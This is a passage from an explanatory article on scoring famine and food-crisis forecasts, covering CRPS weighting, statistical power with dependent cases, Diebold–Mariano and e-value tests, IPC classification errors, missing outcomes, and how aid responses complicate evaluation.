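The model's average CRPS beat that of a "no deaths" forecast by between 0.009 and 0.015 in every year, but its skill varied twelvefold because skill divides that improvement by the "no deaths" score, which a few enormous battles in 2021 and 2022 dominated. Across the six years, the correlation between the model's average CRPS and the total number of deaths was 0.99998, so a year's raw score reflects almost nothing except how violent the year was. If someone applied the CRPS to the number of people in Phase 5, a single crisis like Gaza or Sudan would dominate the scores in the same way.

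Differences between good and bad models also shrink when almost every case is a zero that is easy to predict. To test whether such small differences matter, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* simulated near-perfect forecasts, then changed the forecast to no deaths in some of the violent cells. Every 10 percent of violent cells altered like this added 0.018 to the CRPS when violent cells were as common as in 2018, and 0.027 when they were as common as in 2023. On average, the best tree models scored 0.007 better than the best reference, equivalent to getting another 3 or 4 percent of the violent cells right. The gain is modest, but the main model beat every reference in all six years.

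The model's ranking depends on how the results are averaged. When the researchers ranked the model and five references in each country and averaged the ranks, the model came fifth. About 40 percent of the 80 countries had no deaths in any of the six years, and in those countries any model that gives violence a small chance ranks behind a constant forecast of zero. In countries and years with some violence, the model had the best average rank, but this comparison selects cases by their outcome, which is the mistake behind the forecaster's dilemma. Ranks are also a poor summary because losing by 0.0001 in a peaceful country counts as much as losing by a thousand deaths in a war.

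### Weighting the extremes

An evaluator who cares most about the worst outcomes can keep every case and change the weight of the thresholds instead. Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proposed this threshold-weighted CRPS in 2011. It multiplies the squared gap at each threshold by a weight w(x) before integrating:

Threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − O(x))² dx

Suppose only numbers above 5.5 million matter, so the weight is 1 above that level and 0 below it. In the example with scenarios of 4, 5 and 7 million and an outcome of 6 million, the thresholds from 5.5 to 6 million contribute 0.22 million and those from 6 to 7 million contribute 0.11 million, for a score of 0.33 million. The evaluator can get the same result by raising every number below 5.5 million to 5.5 million, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculating the ordinary CRPS.

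The weighted score is proper, and it avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it still penalizes false alarms. For example, if the outcome had been 4 million, the same forecast would have scored 0.17 million because it gave a one-in-three chance of 7 million. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) points out that which of two imperfect forecasts scores better depends on the choice of score, so here too the evaluator has to fix the weights in advance.

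Weighting concentrates the score on the tail of the distribution but doesn't make it good at judging small probabilities. Suppose a country has a 1 percent chance of 15 million people in need and will otherwise have no more than 10 million, and the evaluator counts only thresholds above 10 million. A forecaster who correctly states the 1 percent chance has an expected score of 0.0495 million. One who rules the disaster out has an expected score of 0.05 million, which is only about 1 percent worse.

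Larger weights would not help, because they multiply both scores by the same factor. The weighted CRPS has the same weakness with small probabilities as the Brier score, so an evaluator worried about rare catastrophes should also publish the logarithmic score for the single event "more than 10 million in need".

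## How many forecasts does it take to show skill?

A score from past cases is an estimate, because a different run of seasons would have produced a different number. Famine forecasts usually have few cases to score, and those cases usually depend on one another. CAWCR's *Confidence intervals for verification scores*, a guide from Australian weather researchers, advises putting a confidence interval around a score, especially under either of these conditions.

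The forecaster of 100 districts from the Brier section had an average squared error 0.043 lower than a constant forecast of 33 percent. That advantage has a standard deviation of 0.26 across districts, because the forecaster does much worse than the constant forecast when a crisis occurs in a low-risk district or does not occur in a high-risk one. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases, here 0.026. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true advantage could be from −0.01 to 0.09. Because this interval includes zero, the result would not quite rule out luck even if the districts were independent.

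### Independent cases

Two competing systems usually differ by much less than that. Suppose a new system's Brier score is 0.005 better than an existing system's over 1,000 cases, and the difference per case has a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15 ÷ √1,000 = 0.0047, so the 95 percent interval for the improvement runs from −0.004 to 0.014, which includes zero. The same improvement would be two standard errors from zero only with 3,600 cases. Even with that many, a system that really was 0.005 better would show an improvement of at least two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 7,000 cases.

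Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, worked out the exact sampling error of the Brier score. For independent cases, its variance is the average fourth power of the forecast errors minus the square of the Brier score, all divided by the number of cases. They found that it takes a few hundred forecasts of an infrequent event to show that a system has any skill against climatology. The number rises as the event becomes rarer. Jarman and Smith (2018), in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*, report that the meteorologist Daniel Wilks judged 3,000 cases sufficient in a 2010 study of forecasts whose errors were correlated over time.

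A food-crisis dataset can reach 3,000 cases in a few months. But those cases are far from independent.

### Why a thousand cases can count as fifty

Neighbouring districts share droughts, wars and food prices. One national working group classifies them all in the same week, often from the same survey, so a single meeting can determine dozens of outcomes. Successive forecasts can also share an outcome. *CERES* issues a new 90-day forecast for each of 43 countries every week, while the IPC typically publishes an analysis of a country every three to six months, so one analysis can determine the outcome of 13 or more forecasts. *CERES* requires at least 100 forecasts before it publishes a Brier score, and it passes that number in three weeks.

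Suppose the 1,000 cases are 25 country-seasons of 40 districts each, where a country-season is one country in one assessment round. If the score differences of any two districts in the same country-season have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall average is larger than for independent cases by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of districts in each country-season. The formula comes from adding up the 40 variances and the 40 × 39 covariances. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5, so the 1,000 cases carry as much information as 1,000 ÷ 20.5, or about 49, independent ones.

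| Correlation within a country-season | Design effect | Effective number of cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0047 |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | 339 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 114 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 49 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 0.030 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is more than four times the improvement the evaluator is trying to detect. Adding districts barely helps, because a country-season never counts as more than 1 ÷ ρ independent cases, which is two here. Forty districts count as 1.95 cases and 400 count as 1.995. To get the equivalent of 3,600 independent cases, the evaluator would need about 1,850 country-seasons, or 22 years of assessments if 28 countries have three rounds a year.

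In the largest published test, the decision-tree model in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* beat the country base rates by 0.004 on 45,515 cases. The test had about 20 windows, typically covering 14 countries each, which makes roughly 280 combinations of country and window. If the standard deviation and correlation were the same as in the example, the 45,515 cases would be equivalent to about 550 independent ones, and the standard error would be 0.006, larger than the model's advantage.

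The correlation that matters is between the scores, or the score differences, rather than the outcomes. In simulations, Jarman and Smith found that correlated outcomes do not always produce correlated scores, and that scores can be correlated when outcomes are not. If two systems make the same mistake about a drought, their errors cancel in the difference, so the drought has little effect on the comparison. If only one system foresaw the drought, it scores better than the other in all 40 districts at once.

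Jarman and Smith suggest a check for dependence between scores that needs no formula. They took 128 scores in time order from a simulated chaotic system and averaged them in blocks of 16, then shuffled the scores and repeated the averaging. The variance of the block averages was 0.15 in the original order and 0.05 after shuffling, so averaging 16 consecutive scores reduced the variance only as much as averaging about five independent ones. This estimate is very rough because it uses only eight blocks. An evaluator of food-crisis forecasts can similarly average scores by country-season and compare the variance of those averages with the variance for random groups of districts.

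### Comparing two systems on the same cases

A fair comparison uses only cases for which both systems issued a forecast at the same lead time. The evaluator subtracts one system's squared error from the other's in each case and averages the differences, which removes variation in difficulty that affects both systems equally. Suppose each system's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.82 with the other's. The variance of the difference is 2 × 0.25² × (1 − 0.82) = 0.0225, which gives the standard deviation of 0.15 used above. If the evaluator had scored the systems on separate sets of 1,000 cases each, the standard error of the mean difference would have been 0.011 instead of 0.0047.

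For the same reason, the difference between two systems' scores can be clear even when the intervals around the individual scores overlap, so overlap does not show that the systems are equally good.

**The bootstrap** estimates the uncertainty by resampling the record. With 25 country-seasons, the evaluator draws 25 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each draw includes all the districts in that country-season. The evaluator recalculates the average difference on this sample and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

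Drawing whole country-seasons preserves the dependence within them, so there is no need to estimate ρ. In the example, drawing single districts would give an interval more than four times too narrow. In UCAR's *History for Brier Skill Score Error Bars*, a support exchange, a developer of weather-verification software says that error bars based on many days measure something different from error bars based on many locations at one time, and are more meaningful.

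The method assumes that country-seasons are independent, but a drought across the Horn of Africa affects Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia at once, and a war can dominate a country for ten seasons. Resampling larger blocks, such as a whole region for a whole year, is safer, but it leaves fewer blocks, and a bootstrap with fewer than about 20 blocks is not very trustworthy. Resampling also can't produce a kind of disaster that the record doesn't contain.

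### Why the interval for a skill score is lopsided

A skill score depends on the ratio of the forecast's error to the reference's error. Both are estimates, so Bradley and colleagues could only approximate the score's sampling error. When a sample contains few crises, the reference error is small, so the same shortfall against the reference lowers the score more.

In the 1,000 cases with five Famines, the system gave 20 areas a 20 percent chance, and four of them had a Famine, for a skill of 0.16. If chance had produced one Famine in those areas instead of four, the skill would have been −0.20. With seven, it would have been 0.24. Three fewer Famines would lower the skill by 0.35, while three more would raise it by only 0.09. The difference between the system's Brier score and climatology's would change by 0.0012 in either case.

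This is another reason to test the difference in scores, as Wheatcroft prefers, and to bootstrap the interval for the skill score, recalculating both the forecast score and the reference score in each resample. A symmetrical interval such as 0.16 ± 0.2 would understate how bad the system might be.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists compare forecasts with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by a standard error that allows for correlation over time. If the result is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level.

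For food crises, the evaluator should first average the differences over all districts in each assessment round. Thirteen years with three rounds a year give 39 averages. Suppose their mean is 0.005 and their standard deviation is 0.03. If the rounds were independent, the standard error of the mean would be 0.03 ÷ √39 = 0.0048. But if each round's average has a correlation of 0.4 with the next round's and 0.1 with the one after that, the variance of the mean is multiplied by 1 + 2 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 2. The standard error is then 0.0068 and the test statistic is only 0.7.

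The test assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed, that the typical difference stays the same over the years, and that the correlation fades quickly. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that when the correlation doesn't fade quickly, the test becomes less able to detect a real difference as the correlation grows, and beyond a certain point it gives false positives. Lahiri and Yang (2016), in *Asymptotic variance of Brier (skill) score in the presence of serial correlation*, found that the conventional formulas understate the uncertainty of a Brier score even for ordinary economic forecasts.

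Averaging over districts discards any information about where each system does better. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) develops versions of the test for many units observed over time, allowing for shocks common to all units. One version tests whether two forecasters are equally good within each of several groups, such as pastoral and crop-farming areas. The causal machine-learning study used a simpler method, treating each four-month window as one observation. This accounts for dependence between districts, but not for dependence between windows when a drought or war lasts through several of them.

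### Checking a record that keeps growing

All these methods assume that the evaluator decides in advance when to test. But forecast records grow every few months, and it is natural to test again after each round and announce the result once it becomes significant. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated this with two equally good forecasters and 600 cases. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level, run after 150, 300, 450 and 600 cases, wrongly declared a winner 12 percent of the time.

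Their alternative works like a bet. Suppose climatology gives a district a 40 percent chance of crisis and a new system gives it 60 percent. The system will have the better Brier score on average only if the true chance is above the midpoint, 50 percent. A sceptic who thinks climatology is at least as good should therefore be willing to offer a bet that turns each dollar into $1.10 if the crisis happens and $0.90 if it doesn't. The evaluator starts with one dollar and stakes the whole balance on such a bet for each new case. Henzi and Ziegel call the resulting multiplier an e-value.

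If the sceptic is right, the evaluator gains nothing on average, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every case and reject the sceptic's view whenever it reaches $20, with at most a 5 percent risk of error. If the true chance is 60 percent each time, reaching $20 takes about 200 cases. Checking after every case lowers the test's power, so a fixed-date test will usually detect a real difference sooner.

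The multiplication is valid only if the evaluator places each bet after learning the result of the previous one. Forty districts classified at the same meeting don't meet this condition. The evaluator can instead average their e-values, which is valid however they depend on each other, and multiply the averages across rounds. If the average were 1.05 in every round, the product would reach 20 after 62 rounds, or about 20 years at three rounds a year. When forecasts overlap because their lead time is longer than the gap between rounds, Henzi and Ziegel split them into sequences that don't overlap, multiply within each sequence and average the results. This reduces power further as the lead time grows.

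Rejecting the sceptic's view also does not show that a system beats climatology on average. The hypothesis is that climatology is at least as good in *every* case, so it can be rejected even if the system does better only in some seasons. In a test of rain forecasts for Brussels airport, Henzi and Ziegel compared two versions of a statistical model whose Brier scores differed by 0.001. The e-value was above 100, which counts as decisive, while the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares average scores, gave a p-value of 0.07.

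Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead test the average score difference, calculating an interval for it after every case. There is a 95 percent probability that all the intervals contain their true values. The method needs no assumption about how outcomes change over time, but the score must have known limits. The Brier score does, and so does the CRPS for the share of a population in need, but the CRPS for a number of people with no upper limit does not. Forecasts with long lead times are difficult for this method too.

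It can take thousands of forecasts to tell two good forecasters apart. One study compared FiveThirtyEight's probabilities with those implied by betting odds for 25,165 American baseball games. The odds had the better Brier score, with an interval of 0.0006 to 0.0027 for the difference, but the interval stayed above zero only after about 10,000 games.

There is no agreed level at which an e-value becomes convincing. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), which uses e-values to monitor whether inflation forecasts stay calibrated, suggests watching for a sustained rise even before the e-value reaches a formal threshold. A food-crisis agency could monitor its own forecasts in the same way for early signs that its model is failing.

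### What a handful of Famines can support

For Famine, the number of events matters more than any of these refinements. The system that found four of the five Famines in 1,000 cases beat climatology by 0.0008, with a standard error of 0.0007 even if every case were independent.

With very few events, a test can also favour the wrong forecaster. Suppose the true chance of Famine is 1 percent in each of 100 independent cases. One forecaster correctly says 1 percent and the other says 0.1 percent. There is a 37 percent chance that no Famine occurs. If none does, the forecaster who understated the danger has the better score in every case by the same amount, so the estimated standard error is zero and the Diebold–Mariano test treats that forecaster's advantage as certain.

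*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) examines this problem for forecasts of extreme values, such as 99 percent intervals. When the outcome falls inside both forecasters' intervals, the difference between their scores depends only on the intervals' widths, which are known beforehand. The comparison therefore depends on the few outcomes that fall outside at least one interval. For some pairs of forecasts, no test can reduce the number of such outcomes needed, however many ordinary cases there are. In tests on seven stock indices, 18.4 percent of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9 percent of those that favoured the more cautious one. A bootstrap that divides each resampled difference by its own standard error largely avoided the error.

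The 18 areas classified in Famine since 2011 belong to only five emergencies. Even if one system scored better than another in all five, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level, because one of two equally good systems would do that by luck one time in 16. Comparing them on the five emergencies alone would also bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

But a short record can still show that a system is bad. The table gives the probability of four Famines in the 20 areas for several true chances of Famine. It also gives the probability of one Famine in five emergencies, each made up of four areas that share the same outcome.

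| True chance of Famine | Exactly 4 of 20 independent areas | Exactly 1 of 5 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 33% |
| 20% | 22% | 41% |
| 30% | 13% | 36% |
| 70% | 0.0005% | 3% |
| 90% | Practically zero | 0.05% |

A system that had given these areas a 90 percent chance is almost certainly wrong, and one that had given them 70 percent is in serious doubt. But if the areas' outcomes are linked, the record fits 10, 20 and 30 percent about equally well, although a donor might act on 30 percent and not on 10. Evaluators can rank good systems only on more common events, such as Phase 3 or worse, and must then assume that the system that is better at forecasting crises is also better at forecasting Famine.

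## What if the official classification is wrong, missing or changed by the warning?

The scores above treat the recorded phase as the truth. But a working group assigns that phase by weighing conflicting evidence, and nobody can measure food insecurity directly to check it. Errors in the record penalize good forecasts, and the worst-affected areas may be missing from it. A warning can also bring in aid that prevents the outcome it predicted.

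### Undercounting near the 20 percent line

*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Baylis and colleagues, 2025) presents data suggesting that working groups tend to underestimate hunger. Donors often suspect that the groups inflate their figures to attract money, and this concern came up in many of the paper's 21 interviews with people who know the IPC well.

The researchers sorted 9,394 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023 by the share of people in Phase 3 or worse, in steps of five percentage points. If the groups making the assessments had ignored the 20 percent line that separates Phase 2 from Phase 3, the number of assessments should have changed smoothly from step to step. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out steps near the line, and compared the actual counts with the curve.

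| Share of people in Phase 3 or worse | Assessments compared with the smooth curve |
|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer (not significant) |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

The surplus at 15 percent roughly equals the shortfall in the next three steps. Groups usually round to the nearest 5 percent, so 15 percent is the highest share that keeps an area out of Phase 3. The pattern also appeared in figures the groups had not rounded.

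The paper infers that 46 percent of the locations in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3 or worse, but its figures support a smaller share. If the 15 percent step has 46 percent more assessments than expected, the surplus is 0.46 ÷ 1.46, or 32 percent, of the assessments at that step. It is a smaller share of all Phase 2 assessments, because Phase 2 also includes areas at lower steps.

A second test used 1,849 assessments for which the researchers had the groups' survey data. Each indicator in the data, such as the food consumption score (a measure of how varied and frequent a household's meals are), gives an estimate of the share of people in Phase 3 or worse. The average of these estimates came to 293.1 million people, while the groups recorded 226.9 million, so the groups may have missed 66.2 million, or more than one in five. The gap appeared in 25 of 27 national analyses and was larger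 where the indicators disagreed more. Bunching at the 20 percent line explains only about 6.5 percent of it.

The size of this undercount depends on how the indicators are combined. Using the worst indicator instead of the average would give 488.2 million people. The IPC trains its analysts not to take simple averages, because an indicator can be misleading in a particular place. The bunching test is better evidence that errors exist because it doesn't rely on the indicators, but it measures only the errors near the line. Some groups may also have lowered their figures because they expected aid. Only Afghanistan had enough data to test this, and the link there was weak.

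Lentz and colleagues found no undercount for Phase 4 or worse, where the guidance is clearer, and their sample contained only one Famine. Their results therefore apply to forecasts of Phase 3 or worse and do not show that the IPC undercounts Famines.

### The same evidence can lead to different phases

*Inside the black box*, a companion study of the same 1,849 assessments, examines whether working groups treat evidence consistently. It finds little agreement among the indicators. In some areas with data on all five common indicators, the group put 30 percent of people in Phase 3 or worse. For those areas, a measure of how households cope with food shortages implied 20 percent on average, and the food consumption score implied 67 percent.

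Only 3 percent of the assessments fell outside the range of phases that the indicators allowed. But the indicators for one area usually spanned two or three phases, so it was easy to stay inside the range.

The researchers then used regressions to estimate how much weight the groups had implicitly given each indicator. The weights differed between countries, which local knowledge could justify, since questions about selling livestock, for example, reveal little where few people keep animals. But the weights also changed from one round to the next within the same country. The indicators explained only about half of the variation in the recorded shares. The rest could come from good local information, political pressure or a dominant participant, and the researchers could not tell which.

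Two equally hungry districts can therefore have different recorded outcomes. The problem may be worse at the top of the scale. *Inside the black box* cites 2023 fieldwork in which Maxwell and colleagues found it extremely difficult to tell Phase 4 households from Phase 5 households, even after extensive interviews and observation.

### What recording errors do to a score

If the true chance of crisis in a district is 90 percent but the record misses a fifth of all crises, the recorded frequency is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An honest forecast of 90 percent then has an expected Brier score of (0.9 − 0.72)² + 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.234 against the record, which is 0.032 worse than the 0.202 expected from a forecast of 72 percent.

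| True chance of crisis | Recorded frequency | Honest forecast's score against the truth | Honest forecast's score against the record | Cost of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.0004 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.090 | 0.234 | 0.032 |

The penalty for an honest forecast is the square of the product of the missed share and the true chance of crisis, so it is greatest in the places most likely to be in crisis. Honest forecasts for those places would look overconfident on a reliability diagram. A machine-learning model trained on the same record would learn to forecast 72 percent and score better than the honest forecaster.

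The missed fifth is only an assumption, because Lentz and colleagues' one in five refers to people, and people missing from the count change an area's phase only when they move it across the threshold. An area with 50 percent of its people truly in Phase 3 or worse, but only 39 percent recorded, is in Phase 3 either way. If the true share is 24 percent and the recorded share is 15 percent, the area is wrongly classified as not in crisis. Undercounting always distorts the scores of forecasts of how many people are in need. If the groups recorded only 226.9 of every 293.1 people in need, a correct forecast of 10 million would look 2.3 million too high.

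Classification errors also affect the reference forecasts. In a district that is always in crisis but has a one-in-five chance of being classified as Phase 2 in each round, persistence would be wrong 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the time, even though conditions had not changed. Random errors make persistence easier to beat. If the group misclassified the same districts every time, persistence would look better than it should.

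**Forecasting the classification** is the simplest remedy. If the question is "Will the IPC classify this district in Phase 3 or worse?", the forecaster's honest answer is 72 percent, and the official record is correct by definition. The forecaster must then predict how the working group will behave as well as how hungry people will be. An agency that reads the 72 percent as the chance of real hunger will underestimate the danger, so it also needs the 90 percent estimate of that chance.

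An evaluator can instead model the error. If the record misses a fraction m of crises and wrongly reports a fraction a of quiet cases as crises, the evaluator converts a forecast of p to p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a before scoring it. With m = 0.2 and a = 0, the 90 percent forecast becomes 72 percent, and honest forecasters again get the best expected score. But nobody knows m. Lentz and colleagues say their methods can't identify which areas the groups undercounted, and the true error rate is probably higher for areas near the 20 percent line than for those far above it. The evaluator can repeat the calculation with several plausible values and check whether the ranking of forecasts changes.

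The CRPS can score the share of people in Phase 3 or worse, which reduces the effect of the 20 percent threshold. If an analysis records 15 percent instead of 20, the outcome is off by five percentage points instead of switching from 1 to 0.

### When two records disagree

The choice of official classification can greatly affect the Brier score. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* includes two records for Afghanistan, with base rates of 90.7 percent (IPC/CH) and 29.3 percent (FEWS NET). A constant forecast of 90 percent would score 0.084 on the first and 0.576 on the second, though part of the gap arises because the records cover different years.

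Measuring disagreement requires comparing the same districts and months in both records. Seyffer and colleagues found that current assessments for Somalia between 2017 and 2025 had an average phase of 2.26 for FEWS NET and 2.28 for the IPC. The agencies' projections differed more, averaging 2.43 and 2.30. The similar averages for current assessments suggest that neither agency consistently rated conditions as more severe, but the two may still have disagreed about individual districts.

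Scoring a forecast against both records shows whether its success depends on the choice of record. Where the records disagree, one outcome is 1 and the other is 0, so a forecast of p has squared errors of (1 − p)² and p², which average at least 0.25. If the records disagree on 12 percent of matched cases, the average of a forecast's two Brier scores can't be below 0.03, even for a forecaster who knows both records in advance. This is about a third of the 0.094 that the decision-tree model scored on the FEWS NET record. If one system beats another on both records, the ranking probably doesn't depend on which record is right. If the ranking reverses, the test can't show which system is better.

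### Missing and late outcomes

The World Bank's *Global hunger nears one billion as food security monitoring goes dark* reports that one in three people in crisis-affected areas were outside official monitoring in 2025. According to Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark*, 18 of the 65 countries and territories selected for a global report had no acute food insecurity data or none that met its technical requirements. Causes included restrictions on collecting or sharing data and a lack of money. War and official obstruction can both cause hunger and stop surveys, so outcome data are probably missing most often where hunger is worst.

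The archives have older gaps too. Bertetti and colleagues note that FEWS NET has no data for Sierra Leone since 2016 or Zambia since 2017. For Somalia, Seyffer and colleagues could not get district-level IPC data for three assessment periods between June 2021 and July 2022, during a long drought.

Missing classifications distort scores if they are more likely for some outcomes than for others, even when every recorded phase is correct. Suppose 100 districts each have a 60 percent chance of crisis, and the working group classifies all the quiet districts but only half of those in crisis. On average it records 30 crises and 40 quiet districts, so the recorded frequency of crisis is 43 percent. A forecast of 60 percent, the true probability, then has an expected Brier score 0.029 higher than a forecast of 43 percent. This penalty is almost as large as in the example of missed crises.

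The problem is milder if the missing classifications depend only on something known when the forecaster issued the forecast, such as whether roads were open. Honest forecasts still have the best expected score, though the score mainly reflects the accessible places. The evaluator can correct for this by giving more weight to the inaccessible districts that the group did classify. If the group classified one in four of them, each would count four times.

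When the cause of the gaps is unknown, the evaluator can calculate the best and worst cases for the score. In the Brier section's example of 100 districts, suppose 10 of the 40 districts with a 70 percent forecast have no classification. The other 30 had 18 crises, and the remaining 60 districts had 9.

| Assumption about the ten missing districts | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|
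| Leave them out | 0.170 | 0.19 |
| All ten were in crisis | 0.162 | 0.31 |
| None was in crisis | 0.202 | −0.02 |

How a tenth of the outcomes are counted can make the forecaster look either good or useless. The last row shows the result of the usual mistake, which is to count a missing classification as "no crisis".

A late classification can still be used to score a forecast if its period of validity covers the forecast date, but its evidence may predate that period. *Inside the black box* points out that people's situation can change between the survey and the working group's meeting, so a classification for June may partly describe April. An interim score can also mislead if disputes delay the most severe findings. The early results would then be mostly mild cases, and a forecaster who had warned of severe ones would look too alarmist until the rest arrived.

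### Agencies graded by their own later assessments

Bertetti and colleagues, Backer and Billing, and Seyffer and colleagues all checked FEWS NET's projections against FEWS NET's later assessments. This ensures the phases mean the same thing in both, but if the agency overlooks hunger in a remote area in February and again in June, its projection counts as correct.

If ten points of the 78 percent accuracy that Bertetti and colleagues found came from FEWS NET making the same mistake in a projection and in the later assessment, accuracy measured against an independent survey would be 68 percent. Unrelated mistakes in the assessments lower the measured accuracy instead. If a tenth of the assessments were wrong at random, even perfect projections would match them only 90 percent of the time. The published accuracy could therefore be too high or too low.

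Evaluators could score FEWS NET's projections against IPC assessments, and the IPC's projections against FEWS NET's assessments. Seyffer and colleagues did not do this, but the two systems' averages for current conditions in Somalia are similar, which suggests that the comparison would be reasonable there. The two are not fully independent, because FEWS NET also draws on reports from UN agencies and non-governmental organisations. Surveys of child malnutrition and deaths would be a stronger check where they exist, although working groups use those surveys too.

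### Did the warning prevent the famine?

A famine warning can bring in enough aid to prevent the famine it predicted. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, Hope Michelson, one of Lentz's co-authors, says of food security assessments that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong".

The figures most often cited on this point come from Backer and Billing's study. Howe and colleagues report them as 84 percent accuracy for Phase 3 or worse and 29 percent for Famine, and suggest that forecasts of Famine may have prompted action that prevented it. But Backer and Billing's abstract gives 84 percent as the accuracy for all phases together, including the many areas that were never in crisis. The gap between 84 and 29 percent therefore doesn't measure how much harder Famine is to forecast than crisis.

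The explanation also works only if 29 percent is the share of projected Famines that occurred, since aid can't explain a Famine that nobody projected. On that reading, the share that the response must have prevented depends on how good the projections were:

| Chance of Famine without the response | Share of Famines that the response must have prevented |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3% |
| 40% | 28% |
| 60% | 52% |
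| 80% | 64% |

The 29 percent fits modest projections with almost no effect from aid, and it fits excellent projections with a very large effect.

Some evidence favours the aid explanation. Backer and Billing report that FEWS NET's errors appear to be connected with differences in humanitarian response, climate and conflict. Seyffer and colleagues cite a 2012 evaluation which found that FEWS NET warned accurately and in time about Somalia in 2011, but decision-makers did not act and famine followed.

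But over-prediction is probably the larger cause. FEWS NET's upward bias extends beyond projections of Famine, and in Somalia it was strongest towards the end of droughts. The projections already allow for planned and likely food aid, so aid could make them too high only if it exceeded that amount, and extra aid is often scarce. Lentz and colleagues cite estimates that funding in 2023 fell short of needs by 33 to 53 percent. Undercounting in the outcome record could also make projections look too high, but Lentz and colleagues found none at Phase 4 or worse, where the Somali projections overestimated most.

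Scoring FEWS NET's written assumptions about rainfall, prices and conflict would help separate the two explanations, because food aid doesn't change the rain. If an analyst projected Famine because they expected the rains to fail, and the rains were good, the projection was wrong for reasons unrelated to aid. If the rains failed, fighting blocked the markets, aid exceeded the plan and no Famine followed, it becomes much more plausible that aid prevented one. *Inside the black box* warns users not to expect projections to match later conditions, because aid responds to projections and emergencies change quickly. That caution is fair for single cases, but if it excused every error, we could never use an agency's record to show that its projections were poor.

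### Forecasts that state their assumption about aid

A forecaster can avoid some of this confusion by giving two probabilities, such as a 60 percent chance of Famine with the aid already planned and a 20 percent chance if agencies double it. A single probability has to include the response to the forecast itself. Suppose the chance of Famine is 60 percent if nobody issues a warning, and falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point in the published forecast. A forecast of 60 percent would then be too high, because publishing it would lower the chance to 30 percent. Only a forecast of 40 percent would still be correct after publication, since 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. But a reader who sees 40 percent may not realise that it assumes a large response.

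The Brier score's guarantee that an honest forecast has the best expected score also weakens, because the proof assumes that the forecast cannot change the true chance. In this example, a forecast of 42.5 percent has a slightly better expected score than one of 40 percent.

If a forecaster gives one probability of famine with extra aid and another without it, an evaluator can score only the one whose condition came true, and the forecaster may influence which one that is. Suppose an agency sends extra aid whenever the forecast chance without it is above 30 percent. A forecaster believes that the chance is 25 percent without extra aid and 5 percent with it. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the agency sends no extra aid and the expected Brier score is 0.188. If the forecaster raises the 25 percent to 35 percent, the agency sends the aid and the evaluator scores only the 5 percent forecast,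 which has a better expected score of 0.048. An evaluator can reduce this temptation by testing such forecasts in places where the agency decided on aid without seeing them.

An exclamation mark after an IPC phase, as in "Phase 3!", means that the area would probably be at least one phase worse without food aid. In its June 2026 brief, FEWS NET projects "Crisis! (IPC Phase 3!)" for December in Kenya's Dadaab and Kakuma refugee camps and in four Chadian provinces that host refugees.

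The "!" mark lets an evaluator score a second event, "Phase 4 or worse, or Phase 3!". Suppose a forecaster gives ten areas a 70 percent chance of Phase 4 or worse without aid. Three are then classified in Phase 4, four in Phase 3! and three in Phase 3. If only the Phase 4 areas count, the event happened in three of ten and the Brier score is 0.37. If the Phase 3! areas count too, it happened in seven of ten and the score is 0.21. The reference forecast has to use the same definition, because past frequencies of Phase 4 alone would be too low.

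The exclamation mark is an analyst's estimate of what would have happened without aid, and it may come from the same people who made the forecast. Nobody can observe that outcome in an area that received aid. Comparing aided areas with unaided ones doesn't solve this, because agencies send aid to the worst places. If 40 percent of aided districts and 20 percent of the others are in crisis, the aid looks harmful even if it halved the number of crises in the aided districts.

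Choosing at random which districts receive aid can sometimes provide a fair comparison. Withholding food from starving people to test a forecast would be wrong, but an agency whose budget for early cash payments covers only half of a group of districts at similar risk could choose the recipients by lottery. The other districts would show roughly how often crises occur without the payments, and evaluators could use the outcomes there to score forecasts of what would happen without aid.

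## What should a report of forecast skill contain?

Readers can check a skill score only if the forecaster publishes the choices behind it, such as the reference forecast and the treatment of missing outcomes. CERES, the Calibrated Early-warning and Risk Estimation System, is a good case study because its developer published the grading rules before the first outcomes arrived. Tom Danny S. Pedersen of Northflow Technologies described the system in March 2026. Every week it forecasts, for each of 43 countries, the probabilities of Phase 3 or worse, Phase 4 or worse, and Famine 90 days later.

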